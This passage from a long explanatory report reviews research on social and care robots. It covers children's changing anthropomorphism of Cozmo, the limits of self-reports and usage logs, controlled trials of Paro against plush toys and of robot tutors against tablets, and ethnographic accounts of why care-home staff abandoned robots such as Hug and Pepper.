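Anthropomorphism rose sharply once the children had played with the robot, held for two weeks and then declined. The overall fall was only 0.2 points, and the final average was still well above the level after the video. About two-thirds of the fall came from the 76 children in the smaller group, just over a fifth of the total, whose scores returned to where they had been before they met Cozmo. Scores for the other 266 barely changed. A researcher who questioned different children in each round would have seen the same small decline in the average and might have concluded that children in general gradually anthropomorphize a robot less.

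The curve has roughly the shape that Lemaignan and colleagues proposed, with a peak, a fall and a plateau above zero, but the peak lasted longer than the few days their model suggests. The peak also coincided with the least reliable measurements. In the first two rounds after the robot arrived, children's answers to the four statements were less consistent with one another than in other rounds, perhaps because the children were still deciding what Cozmo was. Dividing the children into two groups is a convenient simplification. A model with four groups fitted the data better on several measures, but the researchers rejected it partly because one group contained only 16 children.

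Few of the characteristics measured beforehand predicted which group a child would belong to. Children who had seen more real robots on television, online or in print were more likely to be in the larger group, with the odds rising by about 70% for each point on a five-point scale. Age, sex and curiosity made no detectable difference. Neither did parent-reported trouble with other children, although theories of anthropomorphism predict that people who lack company see more of a mind in machines. Kühne and colleagues caution that this was an imprecise test of the theory, because a child who struggles to make friends may still have good company at home.

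### Believing in a robot and playing with it

The children's use of Cozmo changed very differently over time. A University of Amsterdam article (2022) summarises the results from the doctoral thesis of Chiara de Jong, who worked on the same project. Of 570 children, 82% said they would be interested in using the robot at home. Their interest depended on whether they expected it to be fun, what they thought their parents would say and whether their friends would use one too, but not on how useful or easy to use they thought it was. Most of the 321 children whose use de Jong followed played with Cozmo for the first two weeks, after which use fell rapidly. Nearly 30% used it consistently for all eight weeks.

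*Children's Acceptance of a Domestic Social Robot* (2024) reports that use dropped most steeply after two to four weeks. Robovie kept a Japanese class engaged for a similar time, two weeks, even though the class shared one robot and each Dutch child had a Cozmo at home. Hardly any children turned Cozmo down before trying it. Some later stopped using it, while others put it away and came back to it, so a three-week gap in a usage log does not prove abandonment. De Jong, Peter and colleagues distinguish *adoption*, the first decision to use a robot at home, from *acceptance*, repeated use over time, and found that Cozmo's adoption was very high but its acceptance was poor.

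About 78% of the children were in the group that kept attributing a fair amount of mental life to Cozmo, but only about 30% kept playing with it regularly. The two analyses used slightly different samples, but if the percentages hold for both, at least roughly half the children still thought Cozmo had feelings or a will of its own while mostly leaving it alone. Seeing a mind in the robot was evidently not enough to keep a child playing with it, so a child who stops using a robot has not necessarily come to see it as a mere object.

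The strongest reasons children gave for not using Cozmo were competition from other toys and a lack of motivation. According to the University of Amsterdam, the decline did not seem to come from disappointment or from novelty wearing off. The claim about novelty is hard to accept as it stands. Most of the competing toys were presumably already in the house when Cozmo arrived, yet for two weeks children chose Cozmo over them. Something must have changed after that, and a child for whom the novelty had worn off might well say they no longer felt like playing with it. Children's explanations are useful evidence of what they did instead, but weaker evidence of why their preferences changed.

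Panels also allow researchers to check whether a change in one feeling leads to a later change in another. *Robots as social companions?* (Sharan, Peter and colleagues, 2025), by a team that includes the Cozmo researchers, examined whether children who see a robot as a companion come to feel more social presence, or the other way round. In a simpler analysis, companionship predicted later social presence about half the time. But some children are always more enthusiastic than others and score higher on everything, which can look like cause and effect. When the team separated these stable differences from each child's own ups and downs, neither feeling consistently predicted the other. Two surveys of a class could therefore suggest that companionship deepens social presence when they have only picked up differences in enthusiasm between children.

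### What people cannot report about their own use

Questionnaires can also miss routine activities because people stop noticing them. Sung, Christensen and Grinter (2009), in *Robots in the Wild*, gave Roomba vacuum cleaners to 30 households around Atlanta and visited nearly all of them five times over six months. A Roomba is not a social robot, but some owners named theirs. At several visits, the researchers showed households a list of 11 things people do with a Roomba and asked which they had done. Most households ticked "watch it for fun" at two weeks, but hardly any did at six months. One household went from ticking ten activities to ticking none, not even cleaning.

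Households that kept using the robot had trouble describing how they used it. By the two-month visit, one woman said she no longer kept track of the Roomba, just as she didn't keep track of her refrigerator or microwave. Self-reports can therefore become less reliable as use becomes a habit, which is the stage that long studies are meant to capture. Sung and colleagues asked their first four households to record their use with a disposable camera or scrapbook, but only one person kept any record, in a diary of her own. Participants also tended to mention the robot's good points, perhaps because they associated it with the researchers who had brought it.

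Logs avoid these problems of memory and politeness. Researchers in the Cozmo project, who had both questionnaires and data from the robot, found that children's reports captured the pattern of use well but not the precise amount. *Technology Acceptance in Socially Assistive Robots*, a review of acceptance studies, also recommends combining questionnaires with recorded use. The studies it covers did not account for how long people had been in contact with the robot when they answered, so the review could not separate first impressions from settled opinions.

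Usage logs need interpretation because people can use a robot equally often for different reasons. Ostrowski, Breazeal and Park (2022), in *Mixed-Method Long-Term Robot Usage*, placed robots in older adults' homes for between one month and a year and compared the usage logs with the participants' own accounts. Use depended partly on the robot's personality, how it met participants' expectations, whether it moved and took the initiative, and whether participants felt guilty. Someone who talks to a robot because ignoring it feels unkind leaves the same log entry as someone who enjoys the conversation. A robot that speaks first will also get more replies than one that waits, so the count depends partly on how its developers programmed it.

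Ostrowski and colleagues interviewed participants one month after the robot arrived. Their explanations therefore cover the period when novelty is strongest, but the longest stays lasted another 11 months. Few studies interview people regularly over a longer period, and those that do are small. In *A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot*, researchers assessed the five older participants four times. They also found that maintaining the equipment can disturb what they are measuring. When they replaced one participant's robot with an identical-looking one, its count of days since first activation restarted. The participant was confused and felt that something had been broken off.

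### When a high count records failure

Smart speakers produce the most detailed logs, because every request passes through the company's servers. *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (Zubatiy, Pokharel and colleagues, forthcoming 2027) looks back on several years of work with Google Home speakers from before language models. Each speaker went to an older adult with mild cognitive impairment (memory or thinking problems short of dementia) and the partner or relative who cared for them. In three successive ten-week rounds, 26 such pairs used the speakers, and the researchers analysed 9,328 interactions and interviewed the pairs at the end.

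That comes to about five interactions per pair per day. The researchers initially considered this healthy use because, following earlier research on smart speakers, they took a high rate of interaction as the sign of a successful deployment. They compared each round with the one before and sorted requests by complexity, from asking about the weather, through setting personal reminders, to using games and other add-on programs.

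In the interviews, however, some of the heaviest users were unhappy. The speaker recognised only a limited set of commands, and older adults tended to talk to it more conversationally than it could handle. One user told it that it was their 49th wedding anniversary and asked for gift ideas. It replied, "I don't know how to help with that." When the speaker failed to understand, users tried again, and the system logged each failed attempt as another interaction, so a simple count doesn't distinguish failed exchanges from successful ones.

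In a later part of the project, seven of the pairs spent 20 weeks with a reminder system that asked through the speaker whether the person had taken their medication. Users often wanted to know why it was reminding them, especially when they thought they had already taken the pill, but the system could not explain. They repeated themselves, rephrased their answers or told it about their pill organiser and changes to their schedule, none of which it could use. About 38% of all user interactions arose from misunderstandings of this kind.

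A fall in logged interactions doesn't show that interest is fading unless researchers also know how many exchanges succeeded. About 38 of every 100 interactions in the log resulted from misunderstandings. If an engineer had eliminated these and people had otherwise asked for the same things, the count would have fallen by about 38%, and a researcher relying on it would have reported fading interest. A speaker that became worse at understanding people could also seem more popular, at least until they gave up.

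The counts also didn't show clearly who was using the speaker. Care partners did most of the setup for personal reminders, so a partner's heavy use could mean the system was helping a person who never spoke to it. Some partners said that a working reminder meant they had less supervising to do. But when the person with memory problems could not learn the fixed commands, partners tended to take over the task instead of continuing to teach them. Both situations add entries under the same account, so the counts don't show whether the care partner has less to do or more.

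Zubatiy and colleagues now recommend prioritizing interviews over counts, even though interviews take more work. They face the opposite difficulty with Robin, a language-model assistant that starts conversations itself. Someone may hear everything they need in a morning check-in and not reply. The log then shows no user interaction, just as it would if the person had been out of the room.

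## Controlled trials against plush toys, tablets and usual care

Interviews and usage logs record what people do with a robot, but not what they would have done with something cheaper. If a resident brightens whenever a care worker brings Paro, she may be responding to the robot, to the feel of something soft in her lap or to the visit. To separate these effects, researchers need a comparison group that gets a cheaper object and the same amount of attention, and few have included one. In *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia*, Lu, Lan and colleagues (2021) found 13 publications on randomised trials of robots for people with dementia. Only four describe a comparison group with a soft toy, and all four come from two trials, the Danish one with the visiting dog and a larger one in Australia.

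### Paro against its switched-off copy

*Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports the Australian trial, which involved 415 residents with dementia in 28 care facilities around Brisbane. Researchers randomly assigned whole facilities to groups (cluster randomisation), so residents in one group were unlikely to come across another group's seal. In nine facilities, 138 residents received Paro. In ten, 140 received an identical-looking plush toy, a Paro with its robotic features disabled. In the remaining nine, 137 continued with usual care.

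On Monday, Wednesday and Friday afternoons for ten weeks, a research assistant gave each resident the seal with the same short introduction, left them to do as they liked with it, and collected it after 15 minutes. In earlier studies someone had usually helped residents interact with Paro, so the helper's effect was hard to separate from the robot's.

The assistants filmed each resident for 30 minutes at the start of the trial and in weeks 1, 5, 10 and 15. During the ten weeks of sessions, they filmed the 15 minutes before the seal arrived and the first 15 minutes with it. Coders timed how long the resident looked at the seal, talked to it, or showed pleasure, anger or agitation, and the researchers subtracted the times in the first 15 minutes from those in the second. Care staff also rated each resident's agitation over the previous two weeks on a 14-item questionnaire.

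Moyle and colleagues reported the size of each clear difference as Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (average in one group − average in the other) ÷ standard deviation

They treated 0.2 as small, 0.6 as medium and 0.8 as large. The table gives the main results.

| Outcome over the ten weeks | Paro against toy | Paro against usual care | Toy against usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | More with Paro (0.61) | Not applicable | Not applicable |
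| Talking to the seal | More with Paro (0.29) | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Pleasure | No clear difference | More with Paro (0.20) | No clear difference |
| Neutral expression | No clear difference | Less with Paro (0.18) | Less with toy (0.20) |
| Agitation on video | No clear difference | Less with Paro (0.12) | No clear difference |
| Agitation rated by staff | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

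Paro held residents' attention much better than the toy did, and residents talked to it a little more. A direct comparison of the two showed no clear difference in any mood or in agitation. Paro did beat usual care on pleasure and agitation, and the toy did not, but the toy's results fell between those of Paro and usual care, too close to either to distinguish it from them in this trial.

The toy's one success is also doubtful, because the toy group already differed from the usual-care group in neutral expression by about the same amount before any seals were introduced.

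The staff ratings are the only measure of agitation outside the sessions, but many staff did not complete the questionnaire, and Moyle and colleagues list average changes for only 209 residents. The researchers filled gaps with each resident's last available rating, which may have hidden a difference. Or perhaps Paro calmed residents a little while they held it, but the effect did not last.

The video measurements are stronger, but the researchers gave each coder videos from only one group so that coders wouldn't learn what the other groups received. A difference in strictness between coders could therefore be mistaken for a difference between the seals, although the coders agreed very closely when the researchers checked.

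Residents with Paro also showed slightly more anger in week 5 than those with the toy or usual care. In the videos, this anger came from a few residents who were angry because Paro had interrupted what they were doing, other residents kept handling it, or someone took it away.

Armband data gave a further hint that the robot and the toy had different effects. *Effect of a robotic seal on the motor activity and sleep patterns* (2018), from the same trial, reports that after ten weeks night-time steps and daytime activity had fallen more in the Paro group than in the toy group, but sleep had not changed. Fewer steps could mean less restless pacing or just more sitting, and an armband cannot distinguish the two.

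### Did the novelty wear off?

The researchers filmed three of the sessions, so they could see whether Paro's advantage shrank as residents got used to it. The table shows how much more residents looked at the seal and expressed pleasure than in the 15 minutes before it arrived.

| Average increase during the session | Week 1 | Week 5 | Week 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking, with Paro | 27.9 | 21.7 | 20.8 |
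| Looking, with the toy | 14.1 | 10.8 | 8.5 |
| Paro's lead in looking | 13.8 | 10.9 | 12.3 |
| Effect size of that lead | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Pleasure, with Paro | 6.2 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| Pleasure, with the toy | 0.7 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Paro's lead in pleasure | 5.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

Both groups had a visitor, a camera and an unfamiliar seal, so comparing them removes the novelty they shared and leaves the extra attention that Paro's movements and sounds attracted. That extra attention did not dwindle over ten weeks, as it should have if residents had looked at Paro more only because they were surprised to see a toy move.

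Paro's lead over the toy in points held steady, although residents looked at Paro about a quarter less in week 10 than in week 1, and at the toy 40% less. The effect size, *d*, rose slightly because it is the lead divided by the spread of residents' scores, and that spread had narrowed.

The results for pleasure were different. Paro had a clear lead in week 1 but not in week 5 or week 10, and Moyle and colleagues suspected an initial novelty effect for both the robot and the toy. Apparently, people can keep looking at a moving object after they have stopped enjoying it, so time spent looking is weak evidence that a robot is still doing them good.

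The ten weeks also gave residents little time with the robot. Those in the Paro group had 26 sessions on average, or about six and a half hours, which is less than the ten hours after which roboticists once expected interest to fade. Some may have forgotten the previous session and found the seal new each time. At week 15, five weeks after the last session, the researchers found little sign of lasting benefit.

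### What the difference cost

In *The cost-effectiveness of using PARO, a therapeutic robotic seal, to reduce agitation*, Mervin, Moyle and colleagues (2018) calculated what the sessions cost a care provider. Paro cost $50.47 more per resident than usual care, and the plush toy cost $37.26 more. Each one-point improvement in staff ratings of agitation cost $13.01 with Paro and $12.85 with the toy. The researchers judged the toy marginally better value and both cheap compared with published estimates for group activities and sensory therapies.

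The staff ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, so the improvement these prices are based on may not exist. The cost per resident also depends on how many people share a robot. A home that buys a Paro for about £5,000 and uses it with three residents will spend far more on each of them than a home that shares it among many.

Moyle and colleagues concluded that a soft toy may be enough where money is short. They advised against using Paro to replace staff time but suggested it for periods when staff are unavoidably busy.

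### Robot pets against ordinary care

Cheaper robot pets have been compared with usual care, which is an easier test. Bradwell, Edwards and colleagues (2022), in *Implementing Affordable Socially Assistive Pet Robots in Care Homes*, tested the Joy for All cats and dogs, also used in the earlier diary study, in eight care homes in Cornwall. Four homes, chosen at random, received a cat and a dog in January 2020, while the other four carried on as before. Staff scored residents' neuropsychiatric symptoms, such as anxiety, apathy and delusions, from 0 to 120 before the pets arrived and again four months later.

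The average score fell from 19.2 to 9.6 in homes with pets and rose from 16.6 to 19.4 in homes without them. Staff in the homes with pets also reported that residents' symptoms disrupted their work less. Communication and challenging behaviour showed no clear difference.

The fall in symptoms is much larger than anything in the Australian trial, but the evidence for it is weaker. The staff who scored the residents knew which homes had pets. The statistical test treated residents as independent, although the trial randomized eight homes rather than individual residents. Of the 83 residents with data, 20 died before the follow-up in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, 15 of them in homes with pets, so the survivors in the two groups may no longer have been comparable. The medians are also less striking than the averages, falling from 15 to 9 in homes with pets and from 16 to 11 in homes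 without. And since no home received an ordinary stuffed cat, the trial cannot show whether the purring and movement contributed anything.

The trial is more informative about everyday use, because staff could use the pets however they liked. The stretches of use they recorded averaged 3.9 hours, and some residents kept a pet with them day and night until staff took it away for cleaning. About a quarter of the surviving residents never interacted with one. Their dementia was much milder, with an average severity score of 15 out of 54, compared with 33 for the others. Some residents were jealous when they had to share. Five of the 18 pets broke, including a cat that somebody dropped in urine.

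Bradwell and colleagues again concluded that there was no novelty effect, based on interviews with staff and on calendars that staff had filled in on fewer than a quarter of the possible days. The pets tended to end up with the residents who liked them most, and staff did not press the others. The pets can therefore be used for long hours even if everyone else has lost interest, as in the invented example of the 100 households.

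A four-week trial in private homes also used ordinary care as the comparison. *Robotic pets may improve positive affect in community dwelling older adults*, in Psychiatric News, reports that caregivers saw more positive emotion in people who had received a robot pet than in those still waiting for one. The caregivers knew who had a pet, and the waiting group was given no other new object to stroke.

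*A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* (Inoue, Kono and colleagues, 2026) compared one Paro session a week with three. It analysed data from 85 residents with dementia in six Japanese group homes, which are small units that resemble ordinary houses. In each hour-long session over a month, staff put Paro on the common-room table, with one robot for every four or five people. They announced that Paro had arrived and then let residents interact with it as they liked. The trial had no group without Paro because the researchers thought earlier studies had supported it well enough.

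Care workers' ratings of the burden of care fell by 2.8 points with three Paro sessions a week and rose by 0.5 with one, a statistically significant difference. The changes in residents' symptoms differed by 2.0 points, which was not significant, though the researchers considered it large enough to matter if real. The pandemic ended the trial early, with 92 participants instead of the planned 147. The two groups also started with very different average burden scores, 5.8 and 9.5, and the care workers doing the ratings knew how many sessions each resident had. Takanori Shibata, Paro's developer, is a co-author but took no part in collecting or analysing the data.

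Even if the lighter burden is real, the robot may not have caused it. Any activity that occupies residents together for three hours a week could give staff some relief. A third group with a switched-off Paro would have tested this.

### What happens when researchers pool the trials

Most trials of social robots are too small to be convincing alone, so reviewers combine them in meta-analyses. Lu and colleagues pooled three trials with 214 participants and found that robot pets reduced agitation, with an effect size of 0.37. They found no clear effect on quality of life. *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care*, a 2025 review of reviews, lists a similar analysis by Ong and colleagues, which found improvements in agitation, positive mood and social interaction but not in depression or quality of life.

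Kim and Jeon (2026), in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, were more sceptical. They collected 34 randomised trials with 2,476 participants, including children, and could pool results from 20 of them. The averages favoured robots on all seven outcomes, but only the result for neuropsychiatric symptoms, an effect size of 0.44, was statistically significant. That result came from six trials, and removing any one of five of them made it non-significant. Kim and Jeon rated the certainty as low for this result and very low for the other six, and concluded that the evidence does not yet support routine adoption.

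The disagreement about agitation comes mostly from the margins of error. Kim and Jeon estimate an effect of 0.32, close to Lu and colleagues' 0.37. But their formula allows for more uncertainty when trials are few and differ from one another, and their 95% confidence interval (−0.07 to 0.71) includes zero. For neuropsychiatric symptoms, their prediction interval, the estimated range of effects in a new setting, is −0.42 to 1.30, so a home that introduces a robot could see a large benefit, no benefit or some harm.

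None of these averages shows whether a robot works better than a cheaper object such as a soft toy. Two of the three trials behind Lu and colleagues' agitation result compared Paro only with ordinary care. Kim and Jeon accepted and combined trials against ordinary care, a waiting list, other activities or a switched-off robot, so their average could favor robots even if robots did no better than soft toys.

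### A robot or a tablet in language lessons

Schools can use tablets as a cheap alternative to robots. Vogt and colleagues (2019), in *Second Language Tutoring using Social Robots*, compared a tablet with a NAO robot in a large trial for L2TOR, a European project on robot language tutors. They registered their hypotheses and methods before collecting data, which made it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. Dutch children aged 5 and 6, from nine schools, had seven individual lessons of 16 to 19 minutes, designed to teach them 34 English words such as "add", "behind" and "climbing". The scores below come from a manuscript covering 192 children. The published abstract gives the number as 194 and reports the same conclusions.

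In every lesson the child played a game on a tablet, for example putting a monkey in a cage. Some children had a robot beside them that gave instructions and feedback, pointed at the screen and acted out the English words with its arms. For others, the robot did all of this except act out the words. In the tablet-only group, the researchers hid the robot in a large bag and played its voice through the tablet. A control group danced with the robot three times and had no English lessons. The robot was nearly autonomous, but a hidden person told it whether the child had spoken, because software could not detect this reliably.

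| Average score | Robot that acted out words | Robot that did not | Tablet only | No lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words translated into Dutch, out of 34, within two days | 7.5 | 7.8 | 7.7 | 3.8 |
| The same test, two to five weeks later | 8.2 | 8.0 | 8.4 | 4.3 |
| Picture test, out of 54, within two days | 29.3 | 29.5 | 29.4 | 25.0 |

Children learned from the lessons, but those with a robot learned no more than those with a tablet. This does not prove that the two methods are equal, but any advantage the trial missed was probably small, because the averages differ by less than half a word, while individual children's translation scores varied by about five.

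The lesson's design favoured the tablet. Vogt and colleagues had wanted more natural interaction, but software could not reliably recognise children's speech or track objects, so most of the activity took place on the screen. The robot may have drawn attention away from it. Some of the robot's gestures were also poor. NAO can only move the three fingers on each hand together, and the children's viewing angle could make "two" and "three" hard to tell apart. The researchers acknowledge that a lesson designed around a physical robot might have turned out differently. But a school choosing between the products available at the time would have had little reason to pay for the robot.

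### Robots that remember and adapt

Other researchers have tested whether a robot does better when it adapts to each child. Their trials compare one robot with another, so they can show whether the robot's behaviour matters but not whether a child needs a robot.

In *Robot education peers in a situated primary school study*, Baxter, Ashurst and colleagues (2017) put a NAO robot and a touchscreen in each of two British classrooms for two weeks. The 59 pupils, aged 7 and 8, took turns sorting pictures with the robot for five minutes during normal lessons, with a teacher in charge and no researcher in the room. Only one of the two robots used pupils' names, looked back at them, spoke in a friendly way, matched its speed and accuracy to theirs and repeated exercises they had done badly.

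The researchers concluded that pupils learned more about the Stone Age, a new topic, from the personalised robot. They found no such advantage in multiplication tables, which the class already knew. Their measure was the normalised gain, the share of the possible improvement that a pupil achieved:

gain = (score after − score before) ÷ (maximum score − score before)

This measure exaggerates losses by pupils who start near the top. A child who goes from 12 to 18 out of 24 has a gain of 0.5, but one who drops from 23 to 21 has a gain of −2. In the class with the impersonal robot, the average test score rose from 76% to 80%, yet the average gain was −0.38. In the other class, the average score rose from 73% to 81%. Both classes therefore finished at about the same level, and a few high scorers whose scores fell could account for much of the reported difference.

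Each robot was used with only one class, so the teacher or the mix of pupils could also explain a difference. The personalised robot repeated exercises, which gave its pupils extra practice that a worksheet could have provided. Between the second and third sessions, the share of pupils who would choose the robot as their next playmate fell by 3 percentage points in the class with the personalised robot and by 14 in the other, but neither fall was statistically significant.

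A robot that remembers children may hold their interest more than it helps them learn. In *Memory-Based Personalization for Fostering a Long-Term Child-Robot Relationship*, Ligthart, Neerincx and Hindriks (2022) had 46 Dutch children, nearly all aged 8 to 10, talk with a robot called Hero five times over two months, for about 15 minutes each time. Hero told every child a continuing story about training for the Robot Olympics. With half the children, it also used what they had told it. It greeted them by name with a secret handshake they had designed together, picked topics they liked and made remarks such as "I know you like sheep". It greeted the rest with a wave and made general remarks of the same length.

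After each session the children rated how much they wanted to continue, on a five-point scale. The two groups gave similar ratings for the first three sessions. By the fifth, the median was 4.8 with memory, while without memory it had fallen from 4.6 to 4.3. Memory seems to have kept interest up for longer, but the evidence is limited. The difference in how the two groups' ratings changed over time narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.07). The children also didn't have to give anything up to say they wanted another session, and the researcher who ran the sessions was sitting behind them.

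Children's feelings of closeness to Hero fell in both groups between the third and fifth sessions, but they fell less when the robot remembered the children. The final averages were 3.95 out of 5 with memory and 3.41 without. Ligthart and colleagues suggest that children may at first have rated the friendship they hoped for and later the one they had. The trial did not test the same conversations on a tablet with memory, so the benefit may come from the memory rather than the robot.

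### What a body adds

These trials test different parts of a robot. In the Australian trial, both groups of residents given a seal got the same furry body, but it moved and made sounds for only one group, so the trial measures the effect of making a soft toy responsive. The Dutch trial measures the effect of adding a physical robot to a lesson on a screen. Every child in the lessons heard the same voice and played the same game, but only some had a robot beside them.

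Care home residents paid more attention to a seal with motors and sensors than to a plush toy, much as toddlers preferred QRIO to its lifeless lookalike. But the seal did not clearly improve mood or agitation more than the toy did. If a seal does comfort people with dementia, much of the comfort may come from holding something soft, which a home can buy cheaply. No trial described here gave residents a seal on a screen, which would have tested whether touch matters.

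Baxter and colleagues cite earlier experiments that favoured physical robots over screens. With robots, people paid more attention, were more willing to follow requests, solved puzzles faster and kept to weight-loss programmes better. These findings need not conflict with the Dutch result. Attention helps when people struggle to start or persist, but a child already absorbed in a game may gain nothing from having a robot there too. A body is most likely to be worth its cost in activities that need one, such as stroking, dancing or handling real objects. The Dutch results are also weak evidence about tutors that run on language models, because those tutors can hold the open conversation that the lessons had to avoid.

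### Fifteen minutes at a time

The trials with the best comparisons involved very little contact with the robot, and somebody else nearly always decided when it would happen.

| Trial | Time with the robot | Who started each session |
|---|---|---|
| Paro, Australia | About 6.5 hours per resident over ten weeks | Research assistant |
| Paro, Japan | About 4 or 13 hours per group over a month | Care staff, on a timetable |
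| Language tutor, Netherlands | About 2 hours per child | Researcher |
| Personalised robot, Britain | About 17 minutes per child over two weeks | Teacher |
| Robot with memory, Netherlands | About 75 minutes per child over two months | Researcher |
| Robot pets, Cornwall | No fixed amount, typically hours at a stretch | Care staff or residents |

Someone had to charge the Australian Paros, take them to residents wherever they were and come back 15 minutes later. Residents received 86% of the planned sessions because research assistants did this work. In ordinary use it falls to care staff, and the robots have no effect if staff leave them in a cupboard. The trials with a toy or a tablet measured what medical researchers call *efficacy*, how well a treatment works under controlled conditions, rather than *effectiveness*, how well it works in practice.

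Short sessions may make a robot look better than it is, because people have no time to tire of it and someone always brings it. They may also hide benefits for the few residents who would keep a robot cat all day, because a trial that gives everyone the same 15 minutes averages their results with those of people who do not want one. Moyle and colleagues thought that longer or more frequent sessions might have had a different effect.

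A short trial could also miss some harms. A child who sees a robot for 75 minutes over two months has little chance to become dependent on it, and a resident who holds Paro for 45 minutes a week loses little human company as a result.

Other trials have similar limits. *Psychosocial Health Interventions by Social Robots* (Robinson, Cottier and Kavanagh, 2019) reviewed 27 randomised trials with children and older adults. Half had 34 participants or fewer. Only six included a follow-up after the robot sessions ended, and none of these follow-ups came more than 12 weeks later. No robot in the 27 trials spontaneously changed what it said in response to what people told it.

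## Why care workers and teachers stopped using the robots

Outside a trial, care staff and teachers can stop using a robot without anyone formally deciding to. Someone puts it away on a busy afternoon and does not get it out again, even though some residents may still enjoy it.

In private homes, people mostly gave up robots that bored them or did nothing useful. In care homes and schools, it is usually staff who give up a robot meant for residents or pupils, so residents liking a robot is only weak evidence that it will stay in use. To learn why staff stop, researchers have relied on interviews and on ethnography, which involves spending weeks or months in a workplace, watching and often joining in.

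### Seven months in a Japanese care home

The anthropologist James Wright gives the most detailed account in *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023). He spent seven months at a publicly funded care home in Kanagawa Prefecture, next to Tokyo, which he calls Sakura. He watched how staff worked before any robots arrived, during six-week trials of three robots, and after the robots were gone. He also spent three months with engineers at the national institute that managed Japan's main project to develop care robots.

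In an article on the same fieldwork, Wright counts 37 care staff and 80 residents with an average age of 89. Almost all the residents had some dementia or a serious physical disability, and more than half used wheelchairs. Staff talked to the residents constantly, even while brushing their teeth or lifting them.

Lifting was the hardest part of the job. Marshall (2023), in a review of Wright's *Robots Won't Save Japan*, reports that staff had to do eight lifts a day for each resident who needed lifting. Anne Allison's review of the same book gives a total of about 400 lifts a day, which would mean around 50 residents needed lifting. Over 80% of the care workers reported back pain.

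The Hug robot was supposed to help care workers lift and move residents. It is a heavy, boxy machine on wheels with a mechanical arm. A care worker positions the resident over the arm, presses a button to raise the arm, wheels the machine to a bed, chair or toilet, and presses another button to lower the resident. Planners expected care workers to be eager to use it.

Staff rejected Hug almost immediately. They said they wanted to care for residents with their own hands, that Hug looked frightening and that residents would not like it. In *Relatives and Robots*, a published conversation with Jason Danely, Wright recalls that one care worker thought it disrespectful to move older people around "like a piece of luggage". Lifting was also a time for jokes and gossip, and staff believed their touch gave residents peace of mind.

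Hug's design probably doesn't fully explain this objection, since many of the staff did not use slings either, although a sling is a much simpler way to protect their backs. Staff were also speaking for residents, who did not all agree with them. When staff tried Hug out, a couple of residents found it uncomfortable and others said it was fine.

### The work of looking after a robot

Hug also took up time. Staff could not leave it in a corridor or bedroom, because a resident might trip over it or press a button by mistake. For every lift, a care worker had to fetch Hug from storage, wheel it to the resident, position the resident, operate the robot and put it away. It was too large for some rooms and hallways, where it blocked other people. Wright says in *Robots Aren't the Solution to Elder Care*, an episode of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, that engineers sometimes did not regard these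 extra steps as work.

A simple sum shows why they matter:

time saved per use = time the task takes by hand − (fetching + setting up + operating + supervising + cleaning + storing)

A machine can do its own task perfectly and still take more staff time than it saves. Hypothetically, if Hug had added one minute to each of 400 lifts a day, the home would have lost six hours and 40 minutes of staff time daily, close to a full shift. Wright observed that losing even a few minutes an hour changed the way hurried staff dealt with residents.

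Sakura used the humanoid robot Pepper to lead exercise sessions. A session involved roughly these steps:

1. A care worker wheeled Pepper to the front of a large room.
2. Someone started it up and tried to connect it to the internet, although the home had hardly any Wi-Fi.
3. Staff explained to the residents what Pepper was. They had to do this every day.
4. Pepper played music, gave instructions and demonstrated arm exercises, which the residents mostly did not follow. People at the back could not see such a short robot properly, and its high-pitched voice was hard to hear.
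5. A care worker therefore stood next to Pepper, copied its movements and repeated its words.
6. If Pepper stopped working, someone had to find out why and restart it.
7. Afterwards, staff put it away.

Asian Robotics Review's *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective?* quotes a longer list of such chores, which adds cleaning, maintenance and constant monitoring. A battery-powered robot also needs charging.

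Pepper failed even though residents were interested in it and staff enjoyed having it there. Care workers used to lead exercise sessions by talking with residents and responding to them, but with Pepper they imitated the robot instead. Wright concludes that the robots displaced human labour rather than replacing it, removed some of the skill from the job and raised costs. Staff spent less time with residents because they were spending it on the equipment.

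### When a resident liked the robot too much

Paro needed the least work to set up, and at first both staff and residents responded warmly. Problems began after a few days, when one man found the zip under Paro's fur and kept trying to take its skin off. Staff thought this was dangerous and moved Paro to a table he could not reach.

A woman with dementia, whom the book calls Ito, became very fond of Paro. She took it to her room on her lap, put it to bed and talked to it, often in tears. Eventually she refused to eat or sleep unless it was beside her. Staff decided they had to ration and supervise residents' time with Paro, and often they simply put it out of reach.

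Staff disagreed about Ito. Hundt (2024), in *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?*, points to care workers who thought that Paro was good for her and gave her stimulation. Others felt uneasy and worried that she was withdrawing into her own world. Hundt, a robotics researcher, suspects that Paro helped her more than the worried staff or Wright recognised. Communal rooms can be noisy and exhausting for people with dementia, and some residents may also be autistic without anyone knowing. Paro could comfort such a person and give them an acceptable reason to leave the room, so a care team that takes it away to encourage socialising could be making things worse.

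Hundt offers this as a possibility and does not diagnose Ito. It is hard to see a refusal to eat as harmless, whatever the reason. But Hundt is right that the book describes residents' behaviour much more fully than their views, and the care team seems to have known little more. Staff who judge mainly by behaviour can therefore withdraw a robot that is helping someone, or keep one that is not.

At the end of the trials, Sakura's director concluded that none of the three robots had saved enough labour, and the home did not adopt them. When staff learned what the robots cost, they asked why the home did not spend the money on their pay.

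Six weeks is a short trial, because staff do all the work of learning to use a machine in the first weeks, while any savings come later. Sakura is also only one home. However, Wright interviewed managers and staff at several other Japanese homes that had bought care robots, as well as companies that made them, and found substantial evidence that most use had stopped within a few months. Those homes had good reason to keep using the robots, since they had paid for them.

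### The same problems elsewhere

In early 2019, Gabriele Vogt and Anne-Sophie König visited four other care homes in Japan and interviewed their managers. *Robotic devices and ICT in long-term care in Japan* (Vogt and König, 2021) describes a home in Yokohama that bought robotic exoskeletons, which care workers wear to support the lower back, but stopped using them. Even a trained person needed a colleague's help and at least 30 minutes to put one on.

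The same home had put Pepper at its reception desk to register visitors. Visitors felt alienated by it and objected strongly, so the managers removed it. When Vogt and König visited, the robot was standing round the corner under a grey blanket.

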